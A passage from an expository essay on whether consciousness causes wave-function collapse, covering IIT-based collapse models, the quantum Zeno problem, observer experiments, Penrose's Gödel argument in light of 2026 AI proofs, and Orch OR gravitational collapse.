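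Their experiment also has several loopholes. All the qubits were on one chip, but Alice and Bob would have to be about 1.8 kilometres apart to rule out signals between them during the longest circuit. The same chip generated Alice and Bob's "free" choices. Alice sometimes misreads the agent's record. Laux and Cavalcanti estimated the error rate at about 2%, which would raise the limit from 0 to between 0.07 and 0.09. The scores still exceed this higher limit, but the estimate comes from separate test circuits and is not a strict bound. Anyone who denied that a photon observes anything can raise the same objection to a circuit with two qubits of memory.

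### If the violations stopped

Wiseman and colleagues had to assume both human-level AI and enormous quantum computers. Laux and Cavalcanti point out that AI has since advanced remarkably, while quantum computers lag far behind. The betting agent needed nine two-qubit operations, whereas Quall-E would need an estimated 10¹⁴ successive steps on 3 × 10¹⁹ error-corrected qubits. Running a capable AI on ordinary chips doesn't help, because they constantly give off heat and discard information, and Alice could never recover the traces.

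Even so, Laux and Cavalcanti note that tests with intermediate friends might reveal new physics on the way to Quall-E, as Wigner originally thought. If the violations stopped at a certain branch factor, for example, one could keep Local Friendliness by supposing that friends above that threshold cause collapse. Quantum theory would then need changing, and physicists would have experimental evidence about what an observer is.

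As in Wigner's original test, experimenters would first have to rule out noise and compare the friend with an equally complicated unconscious device. A quantum computer makes that comparison easier, because they could run Quall-E and then a meaningless program with the same number of operations on the same qubits. If both failed, the cause might be noise or a collapse that depends on size or mass. If only Quall-E failed, and kept failing as engineers reduced the noise, that would be the first experimental evidence for Wigner's claim that minds don't obey the Schrödinger equation.

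If Quall-E passed, someone who considered it conscious would have to give up Wigner's claim and one of the four metaphysical assumptions. Someone who didn't could keep both the claim and Local Friendliness for conscious observers, and would probably want the test repeated with a friend made of neurons.

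## Can consciousness collapse the wave function in a precise theory?

Wigner proposed that consciousness collapses quantum states, but he gave no equation for it. The philosopher David Albert objected in 1992 that such a proposal isn't yet a physical theory. If a system behaves differently when it is conscious, physicists have to know exactly which systems are conscious before they can predict anything. But the word "conscious", Albert wrote, "simply doesn't have any absolutely precise meaning in ordinary language".

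Chalmers and McQueen quote this passage and think they can answer it by replacing the vague word with a mathematical criterion. Many criteria are possible, but they lead to different predictions about when interference will disappear, so experimenters could in principle choose between them. If that is right, Albert showed only that Wigner's proposal was unfinished.

Chalmers and McQueen tried to develop a precise theory in which consciousness collapses the wave function, though they do not endorse the result. Both have considerable sympathy for many worlds, and in slides for a talk they concede that the idea of consciousness causing collapse "seems flaky, and has never been made rigorous".

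Chalmers and McQueen had to decide what collapses. The physicist Henry Stapp holds that consciousness collapses whatever property a person is observing, so he needs a separate mental process to determine which property that is. He calls this process asking a question of nature. Chalmers and McQueen instead assume that collapse always begins with the physical states that accompany experiences. In von Neumann's chain, the superposition spreads from the measuring device to the eye and brain until it reaches these states. They then collapse, along with everything entangled with them.

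### Why nobody could wake up

In the simplest version of the theory, conscious states can never be in a superposition. This fits Wigner's objection that a friend in a superposition would be in suspended animation, but it conflicts with the quantum Zeno effect.

Take a system that changes smoothly from state 0 to state 1 in one second, passing through superpositions of the two on the way. If nobody checks it, it is certain to be in state 1 at the end. Now suppose someone checks it after a tenth of a second. The probability of finding it in state 1 is only sin² 9°, or about 0.024. Otherwise the check collapses it back to state 0, and it has to start again. With N evenly spaced checks, the last of them at the end of the second, the probability of finding it in state 0 every time is

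[cos²(90°/N)]ᴺ

| Number of checks | Probability that it never leaves state 0 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

*Understanding the quantum Zeno effect* derives the factor for each check, and *Quantum measurements and new concepts for experiments with trapped ions* gives a general formula for repeated checks on a single ion. At first, the probability of a change grows with the square of the time. Checking ten times as often therefore makes a change about a hundred times less likely at each check, and about ten times less likely overall. If the checks were continuous, the system would never change.

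Alan Turing first described the quantum Zeno effect, and in 1990 experimenters used it to slow changes in real systems. *Perspectives on the quantum Zeno paradox* calls the effect uncontroversial, although measurements are often too slow to produce it. Watching a kettle doesn't stop it from boiling because watching is nothing like a perfect, continuous measurement.

A law that forbids superpositions of conscious states would act exactly like a continuous measurement of consciousness. Under the Schrödinger equation, a sleeper's brain can wake only by first entering a superposition in which the conscious state has a tiny amplitude. If the law forbids that superposition, the brain's state collapses at once, almost certainly back to the unconscious one. As Chalmers and McQueen put it, we could never wake up from a nap. Consciousness also could never have appeared in a universe that began without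 it.

Chalmers and McQueen (2022), in *Zeno Goes to Copenhagen*, extend the problem to almost any theory in which measurement causes collapse. If a particle can be in a superposition of being measured and not being measured, the standard rule doesn't determine whether it collapses. If it can't, no measurement can ever begin.

One possible solution is to make the mind much more independent of the brain. If a given experience didn't always come with the same brain state, the experience could stay definite while the brain passed through superpositions. But the usual psychophysical laws would not be enough, since they tie each experience to a physical state. The mind would need its own laws for how it changes. Stapp, for example, treats the mind's choices as basic but doesn't give such laws.

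### A shape for each experience

Chalmers and McQueen prefer to weaken the law. In their model, conscious states can enter superpositions but tend to collapse, and do so faster the more the experiences differ. To measure that difference, they use neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, though they say another sufficiently precise theory would also work.

IIT assigns every system a number, Φ (phi), for its amount of consciousness. Φ measures how far the system's present state constrains its past and future states, beyond what its parts do separately. The standard example is a pair of units, A and B, each of which can be 0 or 1. At every step they swap values, so if A is 1 and B is 0, A will next be 0 and B will be 1. In IIT 3.0, the 2014 version of the theory, the pair has a Φ of 1. Two units that don't interact have a Φ of 0.

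The kind of experience a system has depends on its "Q-shape" (qualia shape). To find the pair's Q-shape, one fixes one unit at its present value, treats the other as random, and works out which states could come next, then repeats this with the units swapped. In the table, "10" means that A is 1 and B is 0, and each possible next state has a probability of ½.

| Present state | Next state with A fixed and B random | Next state with B fixed and A random |
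|---|---|---|
| 10 | 01 or 11 | 00 or 01 |
| 00 | 00 or 10 | 00 or 01 |

Working backwards to the previous state gives the same probabilities. The complete Q-shape consists of all these probabilities and a weight for each part of the system. The states 10 and 00 have the same Φ but different Q-shapes, so Chalmers and McQueen treat them as two different, extremely simple experiences. They call a superposition of the two states "Schrödinger's dyad".

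### Collapse by degrees

For the collapse itself, they adapt a theory by the physicist Philip Pearle, who compared it to a gambling game. One player starts with $60 and another with $40. They toss a coin repeatedly, and the loser of each toss pays the winner a dollar until one player has all the money. The first player has a 60% chance of winning. In Pearle's theory, the squared amplitudes of a superposition fluctuate in the same way until one of them reaches 1. Each one's chance of reaching 1 equals its initial value, as the Born rule requires.

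The theory also determines how fast this happens. Each alternative i gets a number, aᵢ, and interference between alternatives i and k fades at a rate of

(ω/2)(aᵢ − aₖ)²

where ω is a new constant of nature. If two alternatives have numbers that differ by 4 instead of 2, their interference fades four times as fast. In Pearle's theory the numbers describe where mass is. Chalmers and McQueen replace them with numbers that describe Q-shapes.

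A brain can then pass through small superpositions on its way to waking up, while a superposition of seeing a flash and seeing nothing collapses before anyone could notice it. This works only if ω is small enough to keep the Zeno effect from returning, but large enough that people don't spend long periods in superpositions of very different experiences. Pearle's own theory has a range of values that avoids both problems, but Chalmers and McQueen list it as an open question whether theirs does.

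### Amount or kind?

Two other groups built collapse theories on IIT without using Q-shapes. All three differ in what they take from the theory:

| Model | What sets the speed of collapse | What becomes definite |
|---|---|---|
| Kremnizer and Ranchin | The amount of integrated information | Position |
| Okon and Sebastián | Differences in Φ | Φ |
| Chalmers and McQueen | Differences in Q-shape | Q-shape |

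Kobi Kremnizer and André Ranchin proposed in 2015 that particles collapse to definite positions, as in ordinary collapse theories, but faster in systems that integrate a lot of information, as measured by Φ. Okon and Sebastián (2018), in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model*, object that the speed of collapse then depends on Φ having a definite value, when in quantum theory Φ could be in a superposition. They instead make Φ the quantity that collapses. If consciousness is a physical property, their model adds only a physical law about an unusually complicated physical property.

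Chalmers and McQueen think any theory based on Φ alone has a fatal problem. They imagine a person in a dark room watching a screen that is in a superposition of blue and green. The person enters a superposition of seeing blue and seeing green. There is no reason to think one of these experiences involves more consciousness than the other, and if Φ is the same for both, nothing collapses. Okon and Sebastián answer that the colour of the screen would affect the surroundings in countless ways, some of which would affect the person and change Φ. Chalmers and McQueen reply that in their example the person sees only the screen.

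Kent (2020), in *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness*, defends the Φ theories in a different way. He argues that blue and green light are unlikely to make exactly the same number of retinal cells fire at the same rates, and that each colour evokes its own memories and associations. So Φ would almost certainly differ between the two, and it would keep changing. The difference might be tiny, but it could still be enough to cause collapse. Similarly, in theories where gravity causes collapse, superpositions collapse long before anyone could measure the difference between the gravitational fields of their components.

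Kent points out that if an engineer built a network that processed blue and green in perfectly symmetrical ways, IIT would imply that both colours gave it the same experience, so the superposition would not contain two experiences. A less symmetrical network could have two states with equal Φ but different experiences, and a superposition of those states would persist. Kent says we don't know what such a network would experience, and perhaps it would experience nothing until the superposition ended.

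He seems to be right that the screen doesn't refute theories based on Φ. Chalmers and McQueen's better reason for preferring Q-shapes is that they want every aspect of experience to have physical effects. If collapse depends only on Φ, how conscious someone is affects the physical world, but whether they see blue or green does not.

Okon and Sebastián also have to explain why people see pointers in definite positions. Their law removes superpositions of different experiences, but it allows a single, definite experience *of* a pointer in two places at once. They suggest that evolution ruled this out, because a brain that sometimes tracked positions and sometimes tracked superpositions of positions would have no control over which it was doing, and so would gain little reliable information. *The Subjective-Objective Collapse Model* (Okon and Sebastián, 2022) also considers the difficulty that,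 if silicon chips could have the same experiences as neurons, conscious systems might have no simple physical property in common. Okon and Sebastián reply that quantum theory allows a quantity that picks out all the conscious states even if they share nothing else. That makes the law possible, but it could then be little more than a list of conscious states.

### The cost of tracking experience

McQueen himself co-authored a more technical objection. Chalmers and McQueen wanted superpositions to collapse quickly if the experiences in them are very different and slowly if they are similar. In *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, McQueen, Durham and Müller (2023) prove that this is impossible if each state is assigned only one number, even for the pair of swapping units.

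The pair has four states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. By a natural measure, the Q-shapes of two states are 2 apart if one unit differs and 4 apart if both do. The four states can't be placed along a line so that more different experiences are always further apart. If 00 is at zero, 01 and 10 have to be equally far from it but apart from each other, so one is to the left and the other to the right. The state 11 has to be at that same distance from both of them, which puts it at zero with 00. But 00 and 11 are supposed to be as different as 01 and 10, and if they share a point, a superposition of 00 and 11 would never collapse.

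One can avoid this by spreading the numbers out, such as by assigning 0 to 01, 2 to 00, 4 to 10 and 6 to 11. Every superposition then collapses, but some collapse far too quickly. A superposition of 01 and 11 collapses nine times as fast as one of 00 and 01, even though the experiences in 01 and 11 differ no more than those in 00 and 01.

The remedy is to give each state many numbers, one for every component of its Q-shape. Each set of numbers adds a term, called a collapse operator, to the equation. Three operators would be enough for this pair, but a general rule needs 27. For three units with three possible values each, it needs 385. Chalmers and McQueen used a quantum version of IIT, which raises the number of operators for a pair to 99.

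A newer version, IIT 4.0, doesn't solve this problem. It describes experiences partly by relations between the ways in which parts of a system constrain one another. One example with three units has 60 relations, and one with five has more than 13,000. McQueen and colleagues expect the same problem for any theory in which an experience depends on how a system is connected as well as on its current state. They don't rule out that consciousness causes collapse. But a law that needs thousands of terms for five units is hard to accept as a basic law of nature, especially since a brain has billions of neurons.

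### What quantum computers could exclude

Because IIT assigns some consciousness to very simple systems, experimenters could test the theory without a human subject. They could put two swapping units into Schrödinger's dyad and look for interference. If collapse should be fast but the interference persists, either IIT or the collapse law is wrong.

Scott Aaronson suggested testing the theory with a Fredkin gate, a component that swaps two bits if a third bit is 1 and leaves them alone if it is 0. If the third bit is in a superposition, the other two are in a superposition of swapping and not swapping. Physicists built a quantum version in 2016 and produced this superposition. The result does not count against the theory, because information in the gate only flows forwards, and IIT typically assigns a Φ of zero to circuits without feedback. Chalmers and McQueen suggest a better test using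 trapped ions that exchange their states. They expect some feasible experiment to rule out the simple fast-collapse version of their model.

McQueen and colleagues describe another possible test, with two photons in crossed optical cables whose outputs feed back into their inputs. IIT is ambiguous here because Φ depends on what counts as a basic unit. If the units are the two photons, neither affects the other, so Φ is zero and no collapse would be expected. If the units are two places in the cables, the polarisation at each place depends on what was at the other a moment earlier, so Φ is above zero. McQueen and colleagues choose the places, by extending a principle from IIT 4.0 that favours whatever has the highest Φ.

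The versions of IIT also differ. In IIT 4.0, the pair has the same experience in all four of its states, so Schrödinger's dyad would contain no superposition of different experiences to collapse. A theory of consciousness can therefore be mathematically precise and still leave physicists unsure what to expect, which restores some of the force of Albert's objection.

Experiments have excluded the most extreme versions of this idea. If every particle were conscious and consciousness caused fast collapse, nobody would see interference with electrons. Experimenters have seen it with electrons and, in 2019, with molecules of about 2,000 atoms. Panpsychists can therefore accept only a slow collapse, or one that begins in more complicated systems.

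A defender whose prediction failed could say that only systems above some threshold of Φ are conscious, that collapse is slower than expected, or that another theory of consciousness is correct. Any of these responses would lead to tests on larger systems, up to a simulated brain on a quantum computer. McQueen and colleagues point out that tests also become hard to interpret at that scale. Decoherence destroys interference too, so to distinguish it from collapse, experimenters would need to know how the speed of collapse should vary with the experience. Calculating the Q-shapes for a large system would be extremely difficult.

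### Tests with people

A few researchers have looked directly for effects of human observers. Hall, Kim, McElroy and Shimony (1977), in *Wave-Packet Reduction as a Medium of Communication*, connected two counters to a detector that registered radioactive decays. One person chose whether or not to look at the first counter. A second person then looked at the other counter and tried to tell whether the first had already looked, since seeing a state that had already collapsed might feel different from collapsing it oneself. The second person could not tell whether the first had looked.

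The researchers concluded that this cast doubt on Wigner's hypothesis, but the experiment tests only a strong version of it. If minds collapse states with the usual probabilities, the second person sees the same kinds of readings either way, and Wigner never claimed that people can feel a collapse happen. Another problem, which the psychologist Dick Bierman noted in 2003, is that the second observation followed a few microseconds after the first, long before the first person could have become conscious of anything. He increased the delay to one second, recorded the second person's brain waves, and reported a difference that would arise by chance with a probability of less than 0.02. That is weak evidence for such a large claim, since a reliable difference would let people send messages by collapse alone.

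In 2012 the parapsychologist Dean Radin and his colleagues reported a double-slit experiment, in which light passes through two narrow slits and forms an interference pattern. Over 250 sessions, 137 people alternately concentrated on the apparatus and turned their attention away from it. The interference was slightly weaker when people concentrated, and the team put the odds of such a result arising by chance at about six in a million. They found no effect in 250 control sessions without observers.

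Jan Walleczek and Nikolaus von Stillfried then commissioned Radin to repeat the work under stricter conditions. They fixed the predictions and the analysis in advance, and the study ran to 10,000 trials. In *False-Positive Effect in the Radin Double-Slit Experiment on Observer Consciousness*, Walleczek and von Stillfried (2019) report that the study did not confirm the original effect, but found a statistically significant effect in a sham experiment in which nobody was concentrating (p = 0.021). Radin had attributed this sort of result to minds, but the apparatus and analysis could produce it without an observer, so they can't support a claim about observers. Radin and his colleagues disputed this reading of the data.

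Even a reliable effect would not have confirmed the theories in this section, in which an experience collapses only what it is entangled with. Radin's participants did not perceive which slit any photon went through, so their experiences were not entangled with its path. If concentration alone had affected the photons, that would have been evidence that minds act on matter at a distance, which Chalmers and McQueen don't propose.

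### Superposed experiences and the universe before minds

To escape the Zeno problem, Chalmers and McQueen had to allow superpositions of experiences, which Wigner found absurd. In their repaired model, people may be in small superpositions of this kind most of the time. It is unclear what that would be like. Double vision is a single experience that people can report, whereas someone in a superposition of seeing an object on the left and seeing it on the right would report only one or the other. Chalmers and McQueen think the superposition might be an unfamiliar experience in its own right, or the person might have both experiences without having them together. They consider these superpositions a significant drawback of the model. Allowing them also weakens the case for having a collapse at all, because Wigner inferred collapse from their absurdity.

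The gradual model does explain how consciousness could have begun. For billions of years the universe evolved without collapse, as one superposition. Eventually a conscious creature appeared in one part of it, with a very small amplitude. The universe then probably collapsed back to an unconscious state. But this happened again and again, until the universe collapsed to the improbable conscious state instead and consciousness persisted. Until then, as on Wigner's view, the universe had no single definite history.

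Relativity is a problem for collapse theories in general. If a collapse affects two distant particles at the same moment, something has to determine what counts as the same moment, but in relativity that depends on the observer's motion. Chalmers and McQueen set this problem aside and would be satisfied if their model handled it no worse than other collapse theories.

### What experience would do

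Suppose a brain is in a superposition of seeing red and seeing blue. In the model, the experience collapses to red and the brain state collapses with it. The person then says "I am experiencing red", so the experience has helped to cause the report.

But the collapse still follows the Born rule, so a zombie whose brain states collapsed in the same way would say this just as often. Chalmers and McQueen accept this, and reply that in our world experience would still be the actual cause. That may save the common-sense belief that experiences have effects. It doesn't help with James's puzzle about why food and friendship feel good, because natural selection can't favour a collapse that leaves every probability unchanged. Chalmers and McQueen mention a version in which the experience of choosing makes intelligent choices more likely than the Born rule predicts, but they don't find it especially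 attractive.

They also say that they are "not trying to solve the hard problem". A materialist using their model can say that an experience is a physical Q-shape, and a dualist can say that a psychophysical law connects the two. But if each experience always accompanies the same physical state, no experiment could show whether the experience or the physical state caused the collapse.

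## Why does Penrose think consciousness needs a new theory of gravity?

In Chalmers and McQueen's model, experiences make quantum states collapse. Roger Penrose, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on black holes, thinks it happens the other way round. Quantum states collapse by themselves because of gravity, and some of these collapses produce consciousness. He gave his fullest case for this in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It has four steps:

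1. No computer program could capture human mathematical understanding.
2. The known laws of physics are computable, so the brain must make use of an unknown one.
3. The unknown law governs collapse, and gravity causes collapse.
4. When collapses of the right kind happen in the brain, they produce conscious experience.

### A computation that never stops

Penrose's argument starts from a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements. Nesterov (2026) explains in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that a proof in such a system is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones. For example, if "A" and "A implies B" are already on the list, "B" can be added. A computer can check every line without understanding the statements.

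Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, there are truths F cannot prove. One is a sentence, G(F), which amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". G(F) is equivalent to the statement that F is consistent, so F cannot prove its own consistency either.

Penrose uses a version that goes back to Alan Turing. Some computations never stop. For example, a program that searches for a fraction whose square is exactly 2 will run for ever, because there isn't one. Suppose mathematicians had a procedure, A, for recognising such cases. They give A the number of a program and an input, and A stops only if that program would never stop on that input. If A never gets this wrong, it is sound. But A must miss at least one case:

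- Let A examine each program n running on its own number, n. This task depends only on n, so it is itself one of the numbered programs. Call it program k.
- Now let n be k. A examining program k on input k is the same computation as program k running on input k.
- If that computation stopped, A would have stopped, which it does only if program k never stops. So the computation never stops.

Anyone who knows that A is sound can therefore work out that program k never stops on input k, but A cannot establish this. Penrose concludes that mathematicians don't find truths by following a procedure that they could know to be sound. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas had already argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that the mind is not a computer.

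### Can we know that we are consistent?

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) accepts Penrose's conclusion about knowably sound procedures but doesn't think it threatens artificial intelligence. Our reasoning might follow a sound program that we can't know to be sound. A program that simulated a whole brain would process a statement and eventually answer yes or no. Nobody could tell by inspecting it, as they might with a short list of axioms, whether it ever made a mistake. Neuroscientists might discover which program our reasoning follows, but they would do so by observing the brain, and Gödel's theorem limits only what the program can derive on its own.

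In his reply to Chalmers and eight other critics, Penrose (1996) grants that this is logically possible but thinks it far-fetched. Mathematicians can use Gödel's method to reach truths that can't be proved from the standard axioms of set theory. Our remote ancestors' survival never depended on such truths, so he doubts that natural selection could have produced a program that gets them right. He thinks it favoured a general ability to understand, and that this ability is not computable. But a general ability to learn and reason could have helped our ancestors hunt and later worked for set theory too, whether or not it was computable.

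*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument, and Penrose complained that nearly all the reviewers, including the philosopher Hilary Putnam, had missed it. Suppose that F contains every method of proof a human mathematician could ever use. A mathematician trusts her methods, so on this supposition she concludes that F is sound. She then adds the supposition to F, which gives a larger system F′, and concludes that F′ is sound too and that G(F′) must therefore be true. F′ was meant to include everything she could work out on that supposition, but it can't prove G(F′), so the supposition must be false.

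Chalmers thinks this argument is much better than the earlier one, but that it goes wrong where the mathematician trusts her own methods. He shows why with a proof largely due to Daryl McCullough, another critic. He starts with any reasoner that is completely certain of its own consistency, and lets G be the sentence "this reasoner does not believe G".

- If the reasoner believed G, it would also believe that it believed G, and its beliefs would be inconsistent.
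- It is certain that they are consistent, so it concludes that it does not believe G.
- But that is what G states. So it now believes G, and its beliefs are inconsistent after all.

This proof doesn't require the reasoner to be a computer, so Chalmers blames the contradiction on the reasoner's certainty that it is sound, not on the idea that the mind computes. He says we may well be sound, but we can't know it beyond all doubt.

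Penrose replies that a reasoner can safely believe in its own soundness if it limits what it makes claims about. He imagines one that asserts every true statement of the form "this computation never stops" and nothing else. This reasoner avoids the contradiction because G, the sentence "I will never assert this sentence", is not of that form. But no computer could be this reasoner. For a computer, G is a statement that a certain computation never stops, so the contradiction returns.

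So either human reasoning is not computable, or we can't be certain that it is consistent. Penrose needs a reason to reject the second possibility, and the history of mathematics doesn't provide one. The logician Gottlob Frege built a system on axioms that he found convincing, and Bertrand Russell then derived a contradiction from them. Penrose points out that mathematicians can correct such errors, but before Russell's discovery, Frege's conviction would have felt the same as justified certainty. *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (Sarma, 2006) quotes McCullough's conclusion that the theorem limits how well we can reason about our own reasoning, and does not show that computers can do less than people.

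The logician Solomon Feferman, one of Penrose's critics, also thought it extremely implausible that the mind is a computer, but he says in *Penrose’s Gödelian argument* that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen his view. He lists several technical errors in Penrose's book, though he doesn't think they undermine its conclusions by themselves. He also objects that mathematicians don't need a special insight into truth to trust a system, because they can sometimes show that it is consistent if a more secure system is consistent. Gödel himself concluded in 1951 only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable.

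### The AI proofs of 2026

*Shadows of the Mind* includes an imaginary conversation with a robot mathematician. Penrose later explained that he didn't believe a computer-controlled robot could produce such "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue". Language models now produce such dialogue, and AI systems have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, that November.

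These proofs don't refute the Gödel argument. If a computer can check a proof line by line, the proof is a derivation in some formal system, and a program that listed all of that system's derivations in order of length would eventually reach it. Penrose never denied this. He claims that for each system, people can see some truth that the system can't prove, and finding a proof inside a system doesn't contradict that.

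But the proofs remove much of what made the first step plausible. Penrose expected that sensitive enough questioning would usually show that a computer lacked understanding. Feferman likewise thought that mathematicians find proofs through heuristic reasoning and insight, and that machines cannot share this kind of understanding. Reaching the Riemann hypothesis by listing every derivation would take far too long, so the AI systems must have some way of telling promising ideas from hopeless ones. That method is computable, because it runs on ordinary chips.

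A defender of Penrose could reply that the machines still don't understand anything. De Toffoli and Duede think that a proof has to give people insight, and the mathematician Peter Sarnak similarly holds, in Xinhua's *Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era* (2026), that the Riemann hypothesis won't count as a theorem until people can explain it in a lecture. They may be right about what mathematics is for. But Penrose claimed that physicists will need non-computable laws even to *simulate* a conscious being. If a program can do what mathematicians do without understanding it, their work is no evidence that understanding is non-computable.

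Penrose thinks computers can't make the step from F to G(F) in the way we do, but a programmer can easily write a program that adds G(F) to F, then adds the new system's Gödel sentence, and so on. Feferman confirms that no mechanical rule can continue this through every possible stage, but nobody has shown that people can either. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) gives a modern version of the theorem, in which an AI system that is accurate and trusted has to abstain on some questions that people can answer. People get the answer by relying on the assumption that the system is accurate, and the paper does not claim that they reason better than machines.

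### From mathematics to collapse

If mathematical understanding isn't computable, one could conclude that the mind is not physical. Penrose wants a scientific account, so he concludes instead that physics isn't computable either. He still held that view in 2024, according to FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?* (2026).

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that nobody could observe the difference. A person says and writes only a finite amount in a lifetime, and some program could produce exactly that output. Penrose answers that the same reasoning would rule out learning any law of physics from observation, since astronomers' data on the planets are finite too. He compares computability with determinism. No single experiment shows that the world is deterministic, but physicists can test Newton's theory and then prove mathematically that it is deterministic. They could likewise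 test a new theory and then prove that it is non-computable. This is a good answer to Maudlin, although Penrose acknowledges that nobody has found such a theory.

Penrose looks for a noncomputable process in collapse because the rest of known physics seems to be computable. As far as anyone knows, a computer with enough time and memory could calculate the unitary evolution of a brain to any desired accuracy. Collapse is random in standard quantum theory, and no program can predict a truly random sequence. But randomness alone isn't enough, because a computer that can toss coins can reliably answer only the questions that an ordinary computer can.

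Penrose therefore needs collapses that look random but follow a non-computable rule. He says the rule would determine *which* alternative results from a collapse, not when the collapse happens. The results would also need some pattern that the brain could use, so they couldn't all be independent random draws with the Born rule's probabilities. This is a much bigger change to quantum theory than specifying what triggers a collapse.

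Even a non-computable rule may not be enough. Turing described oracle machines, which are computers that can also determine whether any ordinary program will ever stop. No ordinary computer can do this, but Penrose notes that Gödel's reasoning applies to oracle machines too, and also to machines that can determine whether any oracle machine will stop, and so on up. He infers that understanding is very mysterious and that the missing theory must lie beyond all of these machines. Someone who agrees with Chalmers has a simpler explanation. If the same contradiction arises however powerful the reasoner is, computation probably doesn't cause it.

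### Two places, two spacetimes

Penrose's case for gravity doesn't depend on Gödel. In general relativity, mass curves spacetime, so an object in a superposition of two places should also put spacetime into a superposition of two shapes. The Schrödinger equation requires a single time, but the two spacetimes have no exact common one, because nothing determines which point in one corresponds to which point in the other. Penrose takes this to mean that the energy of the superposition is slightly indefinite. In quantum theory, an unstable particle whose energy is uncertain by an amount ΔE typically lasts for about ħ/ΔE, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, or 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. By analogy, he gives the superposition a lifetime of

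τ ≈ ħ/E_G

E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the densities in the two arrangements and G is now Newton's gravitational constant,

E_G = (G/2) ∬ [ρ₁(x) − ρ₂(x)] [ρ₁(y) − ρ₂(y)] / |x − y| d³x d³y

Physicists use slightly different numerical factors in E_G. With the one used here, E_G for a rigid object is the energy it would take to pull apart two completely overlapping copies of the object, against their gravitational attraction, to the distance between the two places in the superposition. For a uniform ball of mass m and radius R in two places much further apart than its width, E_G is about 6Gm²/5R.

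A water droplet with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre has a mass of 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, which gives an E_G of 1.4 × 10⁻³³ joules and a lifetime of 0.075 seconds. The lifetime depends very strongly on size:

| Radius of droplet | E_G (joules) | Lifetime of superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 mm | 1.4 × 10⁻³⁸ | About two hours |
| 0.001 mm | 1.4 × 10⁻³³ | 0.075 seconds |
| 0.01 mm | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁸ | Less than a millionth of a second |

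For a single proton, the same formula gives more than ten million years. So this one rule, known as objective reduction, would explain why physicists see interference with particles but never see a pointer in two places at once. Unlike most collapse theories, it has no adjustable constant.

The formula rests on an analogy, not on a derivation from a theory of quantum gravity. Penrose described his proposals as a way to get the orders of magnitude. Lajos Diósi had published a very similar model in 1989. Giancarlo Ghirardi and his colleagues found a problem with it, which they could repair only by adding a new constant. In Diósi's model the results of collapses are random, and neither computability nor the mind plays any part. Gravity could therefore cause collapse even if Penrose is wrong about everything else. Penrose's formula gives the time at which a superposition collapses but not how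 the result is selected, and he needs the non-computable rule for that.

### Collapse in the brain

The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might happen in the brain's microtubules, which are hollow tubes inside cells, made of a protein called tubulin. Microtubules form part of the cell's skeleton and serve as tracks for transporting materials. Hameroff thought that they also process information, because each tubulin can switch between shapes. He and Penrose developed the model of orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR.

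In this model, many tubulins enter a joint superposition of shapes. The superposition grows until its E_G is large enough for it to collapse, unless the surroundings destroy it first. The collapse leaves one pattern of shapes, which changes the strengths of connections between neurons. Penrose expected a single collapse to involve at least thousands of neurons. The cell's other machinery tunes, or "orchestrates", the process, and each such collapse is a moment of conscious experience.

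Hameroff and Penrose often use the example of 25 milliseconds between moments, which corresponds to brain waves at 40 hertz, within the range that Crick and Koch had linked to consciousness. The formula then requires

E_G ≈ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴)/0.025 ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules

This is about a hundred-trillionth of the energy of one photon of visible light, but gravity is so weak that reaching it takes an enormous number of tubulins. If the two shapes differ only in that each atomic nucleus has moved by its own width, each carbon nucleus contributes roughly 7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ joules. A tubulin has the mass of about 9,000 carbon atoms, so it contributes about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ joules, and the superposition has to include tens of billions of tubulins. Experiments would have to determine whether anything like this could survive in a warm, wet brain.

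Other cells, including those in the liver, also contain microtubules. To explain why the liver isn't conscious, Penrose says that microtubules in neurons are more numerous and more stable, and lie parallel to one another instead of spreading out from the cell's centre. He thinks single cells contain some of the ingredients of consciousness, but he doesn't claim that they have any significant consciousness.

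### Wigner in reverse

In 1961, Wigner held that the friend's awareness of the result caused the collapse. Penrose insists that observers play no part in it. In his theory, a pointer heavy enough to see collapses on its own almost at once, so the friend looks at something that is already definite. The theory therefore allows rocks and radioactive samples to have had definite histories before there were minds.

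With the friend in the sealed laboratory, Wigner and Penrose would both expect Wigner's test to succeed only half the time. If an unconscious device replaced the friend and moved as much mass as the friend would have, Penrose would still expect the test to succeed only half the time, but Wigner would expect it to succeed every time.

If consciousness causes collapse, as Wigner proposed, physicists could detect consciousness by observing the collapses it causes. In Orch OR, collapse gives rise to consciousness instead, but it also happens in unconscious things, so observing a collapse doesn't show that anyone is having an experience.

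### Understanding without experience

The Gödel argument is about what mathematicians can do, so *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) classes it with objections about a system's inputs and outputs rather than those about its inner workings or what it is made of. If the argument succeeded, it would show that no computer could match a mathematician's output. But explaining how people prove theorems is one of the easy problems, and a baby can feel a stomach ache without understanding any mathematics.

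Penrose accepts that his argument for non-computable processes covers only understanding. He believes that they are essential to other aspects of consciousness too, and he expects that explaining how a physical system can understand would shed light on felt qualities. He may be right, but this is a hope rather than part of his argument. If he is wrong, the pain of a toothache could arise from entirely computable processes.

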